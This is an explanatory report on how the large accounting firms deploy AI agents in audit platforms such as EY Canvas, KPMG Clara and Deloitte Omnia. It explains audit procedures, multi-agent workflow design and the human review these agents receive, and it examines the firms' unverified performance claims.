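# AI agents in accounting and audit firms: how platforms coordinate them, what people still review, and who is accountable

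## What is an audit procedure, and who normally checks it?

A financial statement audit is an independent examination of an organisation's annual accounts. It ends with a written opinion on whether the accounts comply, in all important respects, with the applicable accounting rules. The auditor bases that opinion on many small tasks called audit procedures, such as comparing a recorded expense with the supplier's invoice. Traditionally, people in accounting firms perform these procedures and pass the results up through several ranks for checking. Large firms now also run platforms on which AI agents do some of the work. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over several steps.

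### What an audit is for

A company's management prepares its financial statements, so investors and lenders rely on figures that the company produced about itself. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors and issues the standards they follow, which are UK versions of international ones. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022), which the regulator last updated in September 2025, an audit is meant to increase users' confidence in the statements. For most companies, the auditor states an opinion on whether the accounts give a "true and fair view". This opinion does not assure users that the company will survive or that its managers run it well. Management remains responsible for the accounts even after they are audited.

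Accounting firms also sell services in which they help clients produce their own numbers and give no independent opinion. In bookkeeping, staff record the client's transactions. In a month-end close, they reconcile the client's accounts, enter adjustments for items such as unpaid bills, and produce the month's figures for management. In tax work, they calculate what the client owes and prepare its returns. An auditor, by contrast, must be independent of the client and tests numbers for which management is responsible.

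Bookkeepers and auditors can do the same task for different reasons. A bookkeeper matches an invoice to a ledger entry to get the ledger right, while an auditor does it to obtain evidence about whether the ledger is right. An auditor may catch a bookkeeper's mistake before the accounts are published, but there may be nobody outside the audit firm to catch an auditor's mistake before investors read the audit opinion.

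### Reasonable assurance and materiality

Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which the FRC defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance, so they do not guarantee that accounts are correct. They collect enough relevant and reliable evidence to reduce audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. For example, an invoice supports the claim that a purchase took place, but somebody could have forged it.

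Textbooks often write audit risk as a product of three probabilities:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a figure is wrong before anyone considers the company's own checks. Control risk is the chance that those checks fail to stop or correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it. Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, and wants audit risk no higher than 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 12.5%, since 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125. In practice auditors tend to grade these risks in words, but the reasoning is the same. The auditor cannot change the client's risks during the audit, so has to respond with more or better testing. If a person or software performs a procedure poorly, detection risk rises.

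A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. When planning an audit, auditors set materiality as an amount of money, usually a percentage of a benchmark such as profit. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) gives the examples of 5% of profit before tax for a profit-oriented manufacturer and 1% of total revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body. At 5%, a manufacturer with a profit before tax of £10 million would have a materiality of £500,000.

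Small errors can add up, however. Fifteen undetected errors of £40,000, each far below the threshold but all in the same direction, come to £600,000 and would make the manufacturer's accounts materially wrong. Auditors therefore also set a lower amount, called performance materiality, and plan their testing around it. The FRC prescribes no formula for this amount and treats it as a matter of judgement. A small misstatement can also be material because of its circumstances. Readers may care about a small error in directors' pay, for instance, but ignore one of the same size in the freight bill.

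The materiality threshold directly affects the amount of audit work. The FRC's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* reports a discussion in which participants linked low materiality to larger samples. They also noted a tension between the judgement that the standard calls for and the standardised ranges in most firms' methods.

### Three kinds of procedure

Auditors classify procedures by purpose. They use risk assessment procedures to find out where the accounts could be wrong. They read board minutes, ask how the business makes money and look for pressures on the people who prepare the figures. For example, managers whose bonuses depend on profit have a reason to leave expenses out. Auditors must revise their assessment of these risks if later evidence contradicts it.

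A test of controls examines whether the company's own checks worked. If the manufacturer requires a manager to approve every invoice before payment, the auditor can check a sample of invoices from across the year for that approval. Auditors must do such tests when they intend to rely on a control, or when testing the figures alone could not give them enough evidence. The latter can happen when a company records its transactions only in its computer system.

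Auditors use substantive procedures to look directly for material misstatements in the figures. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) divides these procedures into tests of details, which examine individual transactions, balances or disclosures, and substantive analytical procedures, which examine relationships among figures. For example, an auditor performs a substantive analytical procedure by multiplying the monthly rent by twelve and comparing the result with the year's rent expense. Auditors must perform some substantive procedure on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low they judge the risk to be. The FRC requires this because the risk assessment is a judgement and may miss something, and because controls have limits, including that managers can override them.

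An auditor may use one document for two purposes, such as checking an invoice both for the manager's approval and for evidence that the purchase happened, but has to evaluate the two results separately because a correct amount does not show that anyone approved it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US public companies, uses the same three classes. The US securities regulator, the SEC, published the board's explanation in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) before deciding whether to approve the board's amendments.

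### Vouching an expense

The most common example of a test of details is expense vouching, in which an auditor traces a recorded expense back to its supporting document. Suppose the manufacturer's financial year ends on 31 March and its ledger shows £18,400 owed to a haulage company, dated 28 March.

A junior member of the audit team first selects the expense. Auditors can choose specific items (such as the largest or those with an odd description), draw a sample meant to represent the whole, or test every item. By selecting from the ledger, the junior tests whether recorded expenses occurred, but cannot find expenses the company never recorded. To look for those, the junior would have to start elsewhere, for example with payments made after the year end, and check whether the related expenses are in the accounts.

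The junior then obtains the invoice, usually from the client's finance staff. The reliability of evidence depends on its source and, when the client provides it, on the client's controls over that information. A confirmation that the haulier sends directly to the auditor would normally be more reliable.

The junior then checks that the amount, date and payee on the invoice agree with the ledger. Here the amount and payee agree, but the invoice is dated 9 April. If the haulier moved the goods in March and billed for them in April, the expense belongs in the year that has just ended and the ledger is right. If the haulier moved them in April, the company has recorded the expense a year early. The junior has to find a delivery note, or ask the client when the goods were moved and then ask for evidence to support the answer.

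Finally, the junior writes a working paper, which forms part of the audit file. It records the items tested, how the junior chose them, the documents examined, any differences and their explanations, and the conclusion. The FRC requires the file to show the nature, timing and extent of the procedures, their link to the assessed risks, and their results. A reader should be able to tell from the paper why the junior accepted a March expense with an April invoice.

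### Who checks the working paper

The paper then moves up through the more senior members of the team. Titles and the division of work vary by firm, but a typical team has a senior, a manager and an engagement partner above the junior.

The senior reviews the work in the most detail, checking that the junior tested the right items, followed up the differences and reached a conclusion that the documents support. The senior may also look at some of the invoices again. The manager considers whether the work on expenses as a whole addresses the risks in the audit plan, whether it is consistent with what the team found elsewhere, such as in the test of invoice approvals, and how the errors found so far compare with materiality.

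The engagement partner leads the audit and signs off on its conclusion. The partner concentrates on the difficult judgements and on whether the evidence as a whole supports the opinion. New Zealand's standard-setter, the External Reporting Board (XRB), explains that under the international standard the partner takes responsibility for directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work, but may get information for this from other team members or the firm.

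Audits of listed companies, and some other audits, also have an engagement quality reviewer, who is not a member of the audit team. Before the firm issues its report, the reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgements and the conclusions it drew from them. The role has its own standard, the FRC's *International Standard on Quality Management (UK) 2* (2021). The reviewer would probably ask why the team accepted the company's estimate of a large legal claim, but would probably not look at the haulage invoice.

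Review therefore becomes broader and less detailed with each more senior reviewer. If the junior misreads a payee's name and writes "agreed", the senior is the most likely to notice. The manager and the partner mostly see a completed test with no exceptions, which can look much the same whether or not the junior was right.

Each audit team works within its firm's system of quality management. The FRC's *International Standard on Quality Management (UK) 1* (2021) requires the firm to design and operate this system so that it has reasonable assurance that its people follow professional standards, and to tailor the system to its own nature and circumstances.

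### Language models, agents and the human in the loop

A language model is an AI system that generates text using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. An auditor can give one an invoice and ask for the payee, the date and the amount. The auditor reads the model's answer, and the model does nothing more until the auditor asks for something else.

An AI agent can pursue a goal across several steps without a person's instruction at each one. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines agentic AI systems as ones that can coordinate and carry out several tasks, or run several software components, to reach a goal, and that act partly on their own. An agent asked to vouch forty expenses might search the client's document store, extract the details from each invoice, compare them with the ledger, look for a delivery note where the dates differ, and draft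 the working paper.

Tools can be agentic to different degrees. In one of the FRC's examples, a hypothetical tool extracts terms from sales contracts and scores each contract for risk, so that auditors can test the riskier ones. The FRC counts this as some agentic behaviour because the tool can carry out several steps and determine whether to refer a doubtful case to a person, although people designed the whole sequence in advance.

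In a multi-agent system, two or more agents share a task, each with its own instructions and often its own tools. An orchestrator usually assigns the work and combines the results. The FRC's guidance does not define the term, but it describes roles that a language model can play, such as researcher, writer and critic, and notes that in many systems a single model plays several of them in response to different prompts. The number of agents on a platform is therefore a poor guide to how independent they are. An agent that extracts data from an invoice and another that checks the extraction may be the same model with different instructions, whereas a senior who reviews a junior's work is a different person.

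The FRC defines a human in the loop as a person who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs at runtime", meaning while the system is in use. With an ordinary language model, the person prompts each action individually and reviews the output as appropriate. With an agent, the person may set the goal, supply information, and step in only at defined control points in the workflow. The FRC distinguishes review from oversight. Review means examining the final output, as when a senior reads the finished paper on forty expenses. Oversight happens while the agent is still working, as when the senior checks the extracted invoice details before the comparison starts, or authorises the agent to write to a supplier.

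The definition covers very different amounts of human attention, from a junior who opens all forty invoices after the agent has finished to a manager who authorises the run and reads a one-line result. A firm that says its platform has a human in the loop has not specified which of these people it means or how much of the evidence that person sees.

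## Which platforms do the large firms use, and what do their agents do?

The four largest accounting networks, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (often called the Big Four), all now use AI agents in audits. Deloitte, EY and KPMG have built agents into the platforms their audit teams already use to plan the work, store evidence and write working papers. Besides using agents in its audits, PwC sells a platform called agent OS to companies in any industry.

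Almost all public information about these platforms comes from the firms and their suppliers. When a firm reports a number of users, it normally counts the staff who have access to the platform, some of whom may rarely use the agents. Each large firm is a network of legally separate firms. The company that announced EY's agents, for example, provides no services to clients. A client's auditor is one of the national member firms, which may have had little part in building the agents it uses.

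### EY Canvas

On 7 April 2026, EY (2026) announced that it was adding a multi-agent framework to Canvas, its global audit platform. The framework runs on three Microsoft products: Azure for cloud computing, Foundry for building and running AI applications, and Fabric for managing data. EY said the rollout would cover 130,000 assurance staff and 160,000 audit engagements in more than 150 countries and territories. It expects agents to support all audit activities by 2028. Bloomberg Law's *EY Weaves Advanced AI Into Corporate Financial Audits Globally* (2026) likewise described a two-year rollout that would reach each step of the audit.

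EY also said that Canvas processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries (records of transactions in a company's ledger) a year. That averages about 8.75 million lines for each of the 160,000 engagements. The figure covers the whole platform, and EY did not claim that agents read those lines. Ordinary data-analysis software can sort and total millions of ledger entries without a language model.

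The agents' first tasks were more modest. According to Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits*, they assign tasks, request information, draft review notes, and find and summarise accounting and auditing guidance. They also summarise the audit file, so an auditor could ask for every conclusion the team has recorded about a large legal claim instead of opening each working paper. Review notes are a more senior auditor's comments on a colleague's working paper, so an agent that drafts them helps check work as well as organise it.

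At launch, EY's agents mostly helped auditors manage and read the audit file. EY expected to add two tasks closer to audit testing later in 2026. Agents would reconcile documents to external evidence and help teams draft standard working papers. Checking the haulage company's invoice against the ledger would be this kind of work.

Claw Times, a news site, counted four agents in the first release: a core assistant and three specialised tools for searching and summarising documents and for administrative work. It also reported about 20 capabilities that EY can combine in different ways, and two more agents due soon, one to review auditors' working papers and suggest improvements and the other to work on reconciliations. The count appears to come from Thompson's *EY's new AI agents will be a steep learning curve* (2026), a Business Insider interview published on the day of the launch with Marc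 Jeschonneck, who leads the transformation of EY's assurance business. Jeschonneck told Accounting Today that auditors see only one assistant and that the framework coordinates the rest behind it.

Jeschonneck also said that once agents support the whole audit, people would still own decisions, form their own expectations, review outputs, challenge anomalies and lead conversations with clients. Forming an expectation matters most in a substantive analytical procedure, where the auditor estimates what a figure should be before looking at what the company recorded.

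Michel Porter, an EY partner who leads its assurance analytics, said in August that EY tests the agents in its platforms for accuracy before release (Accounting Today, *EY leverages AI for audit*, 2026). He said that after release, a preparer and a reviewer check the AI's work, and auditors reach the final conclusion themselves. He did not say how much of the underlying evidence the preparer or the reviewer opens.

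### KPMG Clara and Workbench

On 22 April 2025, a year before EY's launch, KPMG introduced agents in Clara, its global audit platform, for three areas of substantive testing: expense vouching, the search for unrecorded liabilities, and accrued expenses (KPMG, 2025). KPMG intended them for more than 95,000 auditors.

All three areas concern whether a company has recorded its costs correctly. In vouching, auditors test the expenses in the ledger, while in the search for unrecorded liabilities they look for bills that the company left out. An accrued expense is a cost that the company has incurred but not yet paid, and often not yet been billed for. The haulage charge would be an accrued expense if the goods moved in March.

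This work is an obvious candidate for automation because it involves many similar documents and comparisons that are easy to describe. Some items, such as the haulage invoice dated after the year end, still need evidence beyond a matching payee and amount.

KPMG said its agents would help standardise and automate "various aspects" of the audit. It did not specify whether an agent would carry out a whole vouching test or only extract the invoice details and leave the comparison to an auditor. KPMG promised to keep a human in the loop and said auditors would remain in control of decisions.

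On the same day, KPMG released a separate tool, Financial Report Analyzer, which helps auditors complete checklists of the disclosures that accounts must contain. KPMG also planned to extend agents to tests of controls and the analysis of financial statements by April 2026. These additions built on an earlier version of Clara. In July 2024, KPMG had given about 90,000 auditors generative AI that could help them refine risk assessments and develop substantive tests.

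KPMG's US firm says in its current description of Clara AI that agents document their reasoning at every step. This record could help a senior see why an agent accepted an invoice dated 9 April for a March expense, but the senior would still have to open the invoice to check whether the agent had read the date correctly.

KPMG's main supplier has published a fuller account of the technology. Microsoft's *KPMG is redefining the audit with agentic AI using Azure* (2025) is a customer story, so it has a commercial purpose, but it identifies the main components:

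- A document service extracts details such as dates and amounts.
- A search service finds relevant material in KPMG's own data and supplies it to the language model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.
- The models come from OpenAI, through Microsoft's Azure service, and from the AI company Cohere.
- A database stores chat histories and the agents' memory.
- Semantic Kernel, a Microsoft toolkit for connecting language models to other software, provides the basis for the agents.

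As of October 2025, KPMG planned to add another Microsoft service, Foundry Agent Service, to the next version of Clara. Auditors could then build and coordinate their own agents for substantive testing and documentation, which would change who designs a procedure. A central team can test one vouching agent before 95,000 people use it, but it would have more trouble testing thousands of variants that audit teams build for themselves.

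Microsoft also claims that the analysis of whole datasets has replaced traditional sampling at KPMG. KPMG's US firm says, more cautiously, that such analysis can reveal patterns that sampling alone may miss and helps auditors target tests at riskier areas. KPMG's claim is easier to reconcile with how vouching works. Software can check a million ledger entries for duplicates or unusual amounts because all the entries are already in the client's data, but it cannot establish from the ledger alone that the haulier moved the goods. For that, the auditor needs supporting documents, and unless the client can provide them for every entry, somebody has to select which entries to test.

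In June 2025, KPMG launched Workbench, a common AI platform beneath Clara for audit, Digital Gateway for tax and Velocity for advisory work. According to Financial IT's *KPMG Launches KPMG Workbench* (2025), Workbench runs on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, works with a range of language models and lets agents communicate with each other. KPMG counted 50 agents and chatbots on it at launch, with nearly a thousand more in development. Because the three products share this platform, an improvement or a fault in a common component could affect all of them.

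KPMG says it assesses every agent and tool on Workbench against its own "Trusted AI" framework. It is also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Outsiders cannot tell from the assessments or the certificate how often a particular agent misreads an invoice.

### Deloitte Omnia

Deloitte launched a network of agents in Omnia, its global audit platform, on 24 June 2026. Deloitte (2026) said the network would bring its existing and new agents into one framework so they could carry out workflows together. Nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff use the platform. Deloitte's own engineers developed the network, and the firm did not name an outside supplier of models or cloud services.

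In July 2025, Deloitte said its auditors already used generative AI for separate tasks, such as drafting accounting memos and performing tie-outs (Bloomberg Tax, *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains*, 2025). In a tie-out, an auditor checks that the figures in the client's financial statements agree with the audit team's documents.

The new agents do more of the audit work itself. CPA Practice Advisor's *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia* (2026) describes agents that analyse information for possible risks, answer auditors' questions during their work and help them evaluate compliance with disclosure requirements. Agents also perform what Deloitte calls preliminary procedures, in which they extract data, analyse evidence, draft documentation and develop "preliminary conclusions for professionals to review".

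These preliminary procedures resemble most of what a junior does when vouching an expense. An agent that can perform them could compare the haulage invoice with the ledger, write the working paper and propose that the team accept the expense. The first person to look at the test would then start from a finished draft, as a senior does when reviewing a junior's paper. That person could examine the invoice independently or just read the draft and agree with it, and Deloitte's description would fit both.

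Omnia also includes a "tutor mode", which gives auditors short training related to their current task. Deloitte says its combination of technology and training prepares staff to supervise and validate AI as well as work alongside it.

### PwC's audit agents and agent OS

PwC's auditors began using an automated planning tool in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax. The tool collects records from the previous year's audit and updates the risks facing the client. PwC said other agents supported its testing of controls and financial statements. Bloomberg Tax's brief account does not include the number of users, the technology or the checks people perform.

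An error in planning can affect more of the audit than an error in vouching. If an agent misreads one invoice, the team may reach the wrong conclusion about one expense. If a planning agent carries forward last year's risks and misses a new bonus scheme that rewards managers for higher profits, the team may never design a test for expenses that managers now have a reason to leave out.

PwC describes agent OS as a platform on which a company can connect agents from different vendors into a single workflow. People who cannot program can build a workflow by dragging and dropping agents, while software engineers can work with the code. The platform supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. PwC suggests using it for work such as procurement, customer service and finance. PwC does not present agent OS as an audit tool and has not made clear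 whether its own audit agents run on it.

PwC says that a company with suitable technology can see results from the product in 30 days or less, ten times faster than with other approaches to building multi-agent systems. It also says that automating entire workflows can cut manual effort by up to 95%, but another answer on the same page promises reductions of "several orders of magnitude". Even two orders of magnitude would leave one-hundredth of the work, compared with one-twentieth after a 95% cut. PwC publishes no measurements with either claim. It tells customers that their staff will need to learn how to evaluate AI outputs instead of assuming that they are correct.

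### Bookkeeping, tax and smaller firms

Deloitte also sells Zora AI, a product whose agents work on a company's own books, using technology from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The agents process suppliers' invoices, match incoming payments to customers' accounts and enter sales orders. Deloitte says in *Zora AI* that they can complete high-volume transactions "without manual intervention". It describes a less autonomous role for the agents in Omnia, whose conclusions go to a professional for review.

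In one Deloitte case study, a large beverage company entered sales orders with 95% accuracy and in 90% less time. Deloitte does not define accuracy or say what it was before the change. If it means the share of orders without an error, about one order in 20 would still contain one. Deloitte attributes the result to robotic process automation, in which software follows a fixed sequence of steps, so the case is weak evidence about agents that plan their own work.

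Zora AI does not come with the internal controls that US public companies need under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate financial reporting. Each customer has to consider how the agents change its risks and then design suitable controls, including where people oversee the work. Deloitte offers to help. The customer's auditor may then have to test those controls. Sandra Oliver, an EY audit partner, told Accounting Today that clients' use of AI in their own systems and processes was making audits more complex, which offset some of the time auditors saved.

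In tax, KPMG sells a generative AI version of Digital Gateway to multinational companies. The firm says its AI assistants automate routine tasks and help tax departments with compliance, disputes and transactions. KPMG's announcement does not specify which steps in preparing a return the assistants complete and which steps a tax professional checks.

Fewer details are available about products from smaller firms. Gaetano (2026), in *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*, reported in September that Cherry Hill Advisory was offering external quality assessments by a team made up mainly of AI agents. The Big Four, by contrast, describe their agents as support for a human audit team. An external quality assessment normally examines whether a company's internal audit department follows professional standards, and does not produce an opinion on the company's accounts.

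### Why the agent counts are hard to compare

In July 2026, a partner at EY Greater China said that EY had deployed about 1,000 agents across more than 160,000 audits, according to *专业服务机构如何穿越AI深水区？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Claw Times had counted four agents in April. EY may have added hundreds of agents in three months. The partner may also have included agents that national firms had built, or counted as separate agents what Claw Times called capabilities.

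EY (2025) defines an agent by four parts: a language model, the data it draws on, defined inputs and structured outputs. A simple tool that receives a lease and returns its length and annual rent in a fixed format has all four, even if it never plans a second step. If EY counted every such tool, it could reach 1,000 agents without having one that could vouch an expense from start to finish. KPMG's figure of 50 for Workbench is also an unclear count of agents because it includes chatbots.

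The number of audits in which an agent performed a particular procedure would be more informative, especially together with how many items the agent tested and how often an auditor corrected it. None of the four firms gives these figures in its launch announcements or product descriptions.

### Claims about speed and quality

Porter estimated that AI lets EY accelerate its assurance work by about 125% to 150%. A task that used to take 100 hours would now take 40 to 44 hours if he meant that auditors work that much faster than before, or 67 to 80 hours if he meant that they work at 125% to 150% of their former speed. The estimate covers both the AI in EY's platforms and the assistants that individual auditors use, so it does not isolate the effect of agents. Accounting Today gave no method for the estimate.

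EY also attributes better inspection results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI. The PCAOB inspects a selection of each large firm's audits, and its 2025 report gave EY a findings rate of 5%, down from 28% the year before.

The dates make it unlikely that agents contributed much to this improvement. Richard Jackson, EY's AI leader for assurance, told Bloomberg Tax in October 2025 that future inspections would reflect the benefits of the AI tools introduced that year. EY added its multi-agent framework to Canvas only in April 2026. Jackson attributed part of the improvement to more consistent methods across EY's audit teams. The firm had also created central teams for difficult accounting questions, moved more than two-thirds of its work to before the client's year end, and dropped some audit clients. If EY dropped the clients whose accounts were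 hardest to audit, its findings rate could fall without any change in how it audits the rest.

The table separates the tasks that firms say their agents already perform from those they have only announced. The last column lists important claims and results for which the firms and their suppliers have offered no outside verification.

| Platform | In use, according to the firm | Announced | Without outside verification |
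|---|---|---|---|
| EY Canvas | From April 2026: task assignment, information requests, draft review notes, summaries of audit files and guidance | Reconciliations and standard working papers during 2026; support for all audit activities by 2028 | Number of agents; 125% to 150% acceleration; contribution of AI to inspection results |
| KPMG Clara | From April 2025: support for expense vouching, the search for unrecorded liabilities and accrued expenses | Tests of controls and financial statement analysis by April 2026; agents that auditors build themselves | How much of each test the agents perform; their accuracy; the replacement of sampling |
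| KPMG Workbench | From June 2025: shared platform with 50 agents and chatbots | Nearly 1,000 more agents | Performance of agents that pass KPMG's "Trusted AI" assessment |
| Deloitte Omnia | From June 2026: risk analysis, data extraction, evidence analysis, draft documentation, preliminary conclusions | Further capabilities, without dates | Accuracy of the preliminary conclusions; how often reviewers change them |
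| Deloitte Zora AI | Clients' invoices, incoming payments and sales orders | Expansion into areas including audit and assurance | 95% accuracy and 90% time saving in the sales order case |
| PwC's audit agents | From August 2025: audit planning; also support for testing controls and financial statements | No dated plans in Bloomberg Tax's account | Effect on the risks that auditors identify; accuracy of the tests |
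| PwC agent OS | Connection of agents from different vendors in companies' workflows | No dated plans in PwC's description | Results within 30 days; up to 95% less manual effort |

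## How is an audit task divided among several agents?

Language models tend to do worse when one prompt asks for many things at once. The FRC explains that a model can use only a limited amount of computation for each output, and that it may give too little attention to some parts of a long request. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Designers therefore divide a large job among separate agents or prompts and use other software to pass the results along. This also creates points where a person can check the work before it goes further.

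KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), written for companies that use agents in their own finance departments, gives the example of a three-way match, which compares a purchase order, a delivery record and an invoice. A single agent can perform the match. In a larger workflow, an orchestrator assigns the match to one agent, research into any discrepancy to another, and communication with the supplier to a third. The orchestrator then sends the resolved case for final approval. The agents share memory and a set of tools.

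### A hypothetical example

An audit task can be split in the same way. Suppose an audit team uses agents to search for unrecorded liabilities at the manufacturer whose year ended on 31 March. KPMG has agents for this procedure in Clara, but the design and figures below are hypothetical.

The team starts with payments made after the year end, because a company that left a bill out of its accounts will usually still have to pay it. The manufacturer made 1,200 payments in April and May, and 180 of them exceed the team's testing threshold of £10,000. The agents do not examine the other 1,020, so the team needs another reason to believe that these do not conceal a material amount in total. For each of the 180 payments, the agents:

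1. retrieve the invoice;
2. extract its main fields, such as the supplier, date and amount;
3. determine the service period, meaning when the supplier provided the goods or services;
4. compare the result with the year-end accruals;
5. draft a conclusion.

For simplicity, "accruals" here includes invoices that the company had recorded by 31 March but not yet paid.

### What the orchestrator does

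The orchestrator first has to interpret the goal. If an auditor asks the system to "find unrecorded liabilities from payments after year end", the orchestrator has to specify details such as the dates to cover, the threshold, and what makes a cost belong to the old year. If it used the invoice date instead of the service period, it would treat a repair completed in March, before year end, and billed in April as a cost of the new year, and so miss an unrecorded liability.

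It then designs a work programme, which sets out the tasks and their order. The 180 payments do not depend on each other, so agents can work on many of them at the same time. But the five steps for each payment must be done in order, because an agent has to find the invoice before it can work out the service period from it.

The research paper *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) gives an example of an orchestrator planning and assigning tasks. A finance professional sends a voice recording asking what percentage of wholesale distribution channels was due to Europe at 31 March 2018. The orchestrator first creates one task, to transcribe the recording, and assigns it to an audio agent. Once it has the transcript, it marks the task complete and saves a short summary of the result. It then adds two tasks to its task board, to find the files and to calculate the percentage, and asks a file agent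 to list the contents of the folder mentioned in the recording.

The saved summary includes the European share and the folder but leaves out the date. An agent given only this summary could not determine which year's figure to find. Much of the orchestrator's work is deciding what information each agent needs, and it can get this wrong even when it assigns the task to the right agent.

The agents doing the assigned work can use cheaper models than the orchestrator. PwC's *Agent OS is evolving* (2026) describes an arrangement that the AI company Anthropic recommends, in which a planning model coordinates several copies of a cheaper model working in parallel. In October 2025, PwC proposed using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for the parallel work, at roughly a third of the cost of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.

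Agents also call tools, which are ordinary programs that do things the language model cannot do or does badly. In the payments example, a search tool finds the invoice and a document reader extracts its fields. The FRC notes that language models are often weak at calculation and recommends that they send calculations to a computational tool and use the result.

*AUDITFLOW* (2026), a research system for checking company filings, takes this division further. Its agents choose what to inspect, but tools retrieve the reported facts and run all the numerical checks. An agent normally cannot finish until it has used certain tools. In the payments example, a similar rule would prevent an agent from concluding that a cost was accrued until it had searched the list of accruals.

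When the agents have finished, the orchestrator combines their outputs. A simple count can confirm that there are 180 conclusions, exactly one for each payment. The orchestrator also has to compare results across payments to find patterns. Eight missing bills from eight suppliers could be unrelated mistakes, but eight from the same supplier would suggest that the manufacturer has a problem with how it records that supplier's work.

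The orchestrator may also decide whether to repeat a step. If the document reader returns an invoice date of 14 April 2062, the system can run the extraction again. Designers usually need to limit retries, because an agent that keeps trying until it gets a plausible date may end up with a wrong one.

### Six roles for a language model

The FRC describes six main roles that a language model can play in such a system.

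| Role | What the model does | Use in the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Retrieves information for a task | Searches for the invoice behind a payment |
| Reasoner | Draws conclusions from information | Works out the service period from the invoice |
| Writer | Produces new text, including instructions to other components | Drafts the conclusion on each payment |
| Summariser | Condenses text | Turns 180 conclusions into a one-page overview |
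| Critic | Reviews an input, often another model's output | Checks that the invoice supports the stated service period |
| Orchestrator | Proposes how to coordinate the work to reach the goal | Assigns the payments and combines the results |

One model can fill all six roles, but a firm might instead use a stronger model as the orchestrator and a cheaper one as the summariser, or choose a model that performs well in a particular language or industry.

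The choice of model matters most for the critic. According to the FRC, a model can usefully review its own output if the review prompt gives it different priorities, but a different model may find problems that the first one missed. Based on the critic's comments, the system can accept the output, revise it or refer it to a person.

Some designers may drop the critic as models improve. In August 2025, PwC reported that when agents wrote computer code with OpenAI's GPT-5, fewer agents could do the work, without separate "validation and judging agents" and with no loss of quality. PwC gave no measurements, and code differs from audit evidence because a programmer can often run it to see whether it works. A separate record of the check would also help an auditor who wants to know why a system accepted an invoice.

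KPMG (2025) describes the agents on Workbench as modular and reusable, so the same agent could in principle extract invoice fields for both expense vouching and the search for unrecorded liabilities.

### What the workflow engine controls

The orchestrator proposes what should happen, and the workflow engine, which the FRC classes as rules-based software, runs the other components. The engine tracks the system's current stage, such as allocating tasks or reviewing results. It controls which component runs next, which tools a model can use, and how the system recovers from an error. It often follows the orchestrator's proposals, but its rules can block them.

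The engine also generates many of the prompts from templates. A designer might write a template for identifying the period when a supplier did the work described on an invoice. For each of the 180 payments, the engine inserts the description and sends the completed prompt to the model, so an auditor doesn't have to type it. A badly worded template would affect every payment, which is one reason to test prompts before audit teams use them.

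KPMG built Clara's agents on Semantic Kernel, and Microsoft describes Clara AI as "tightly aligned" with that toolkit's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. The framework's documentation shows how this kind of system works, but not how KPMG has configured Clara. Microsoft calls each unit of work an executor, which can be an AI agent or ordinary code. Executors are connected by edges, which can have conditions attached. In the payments example, one edge would lead from retrieval to extraction if the search found an invoice, and another would lead to an auditor if it did not. Microsoft (2026) explains on its developer blog that developers define this network of steps, and the framework runs it, moves data between steps and handles error propagation.

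### Fixed and planned sequences

Designers can fix the five steps in advance or let the orchestrator plan them. The FRC believes that specifying the workflow in detail usually reduces risk more but makes the system less flexible.

If the search tool cannot find an invoice, a fixed sequence might refer the payment to an auditor. An orchestrator that plans its own work could first look for a delivery note or a statement from the supplier. It might also notice that three of the missing invoices came from the same maintenance contractor and examine payments to that contractor below £10,000, as a good junior auditor probably would. A fixed sequence would include these steps only if its designers had thought of them.

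However, the same freedom would allow the orchestrator to accept a purchase order in place of the missing invoice. A purchase order shows that the manufacturer ordered a repair, but not when the contractor did it. A system that can plan is also harder to test, because a firm can try every branch of a short fixed sequence before release but not every plan a language model might produce.

Some designs fall between these extremes. The FRC warns that a strictly linear sequence can be too brittle because it cannot return to an earlier step when new information appears, and it suggests adding branches and loops. In its contract review example, the sequence is fixed except that the language model can refer a doubtful case to an auditor when extracting a contract term or when evaluating it.

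Microsoft recommends agents for open-ended tasks and workflows for processes with well-defined steps, and tells developers not to use an agent if they can write an ordinary function. Comparing an amount with a list of accruals is a task for a function. A language model is better used to work out from a vague invoice description when a contractor did the work. Microsoft also notes that each more powerful pattern adds complexity.

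KPMG seems to be moving towards more planning by agents. In an interview with Zaki for CFO.com, Thomas Mackenzie, the firm's US audit chief technology officer, described how Clara tests expenses. The agent identifies which expenses need testing, takes in the supporting documents, extracts the data, generates the working paper and runs the test. An auditor then reviews the outcome. KPMG's launch announcement had not specified how much of a test the agents would perform. Mackenzie gave only this example and did not say whether the agent follows a fixed sequence or can plan its own steps.

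In April 2026, KPMG announced that it would pilot what it calls orchestration agents as soon as that summer. According to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026), these agents choose which other agents suit a task and start the steps that follow. KPMG planned to use them to audit the value of physical assets, such as equipment and warehouses, and companies' revenue processes. Controllers Council's *Why audit firms are rewriting the role of the modern accountant* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that one orchestration agent could manage more than 20 others.

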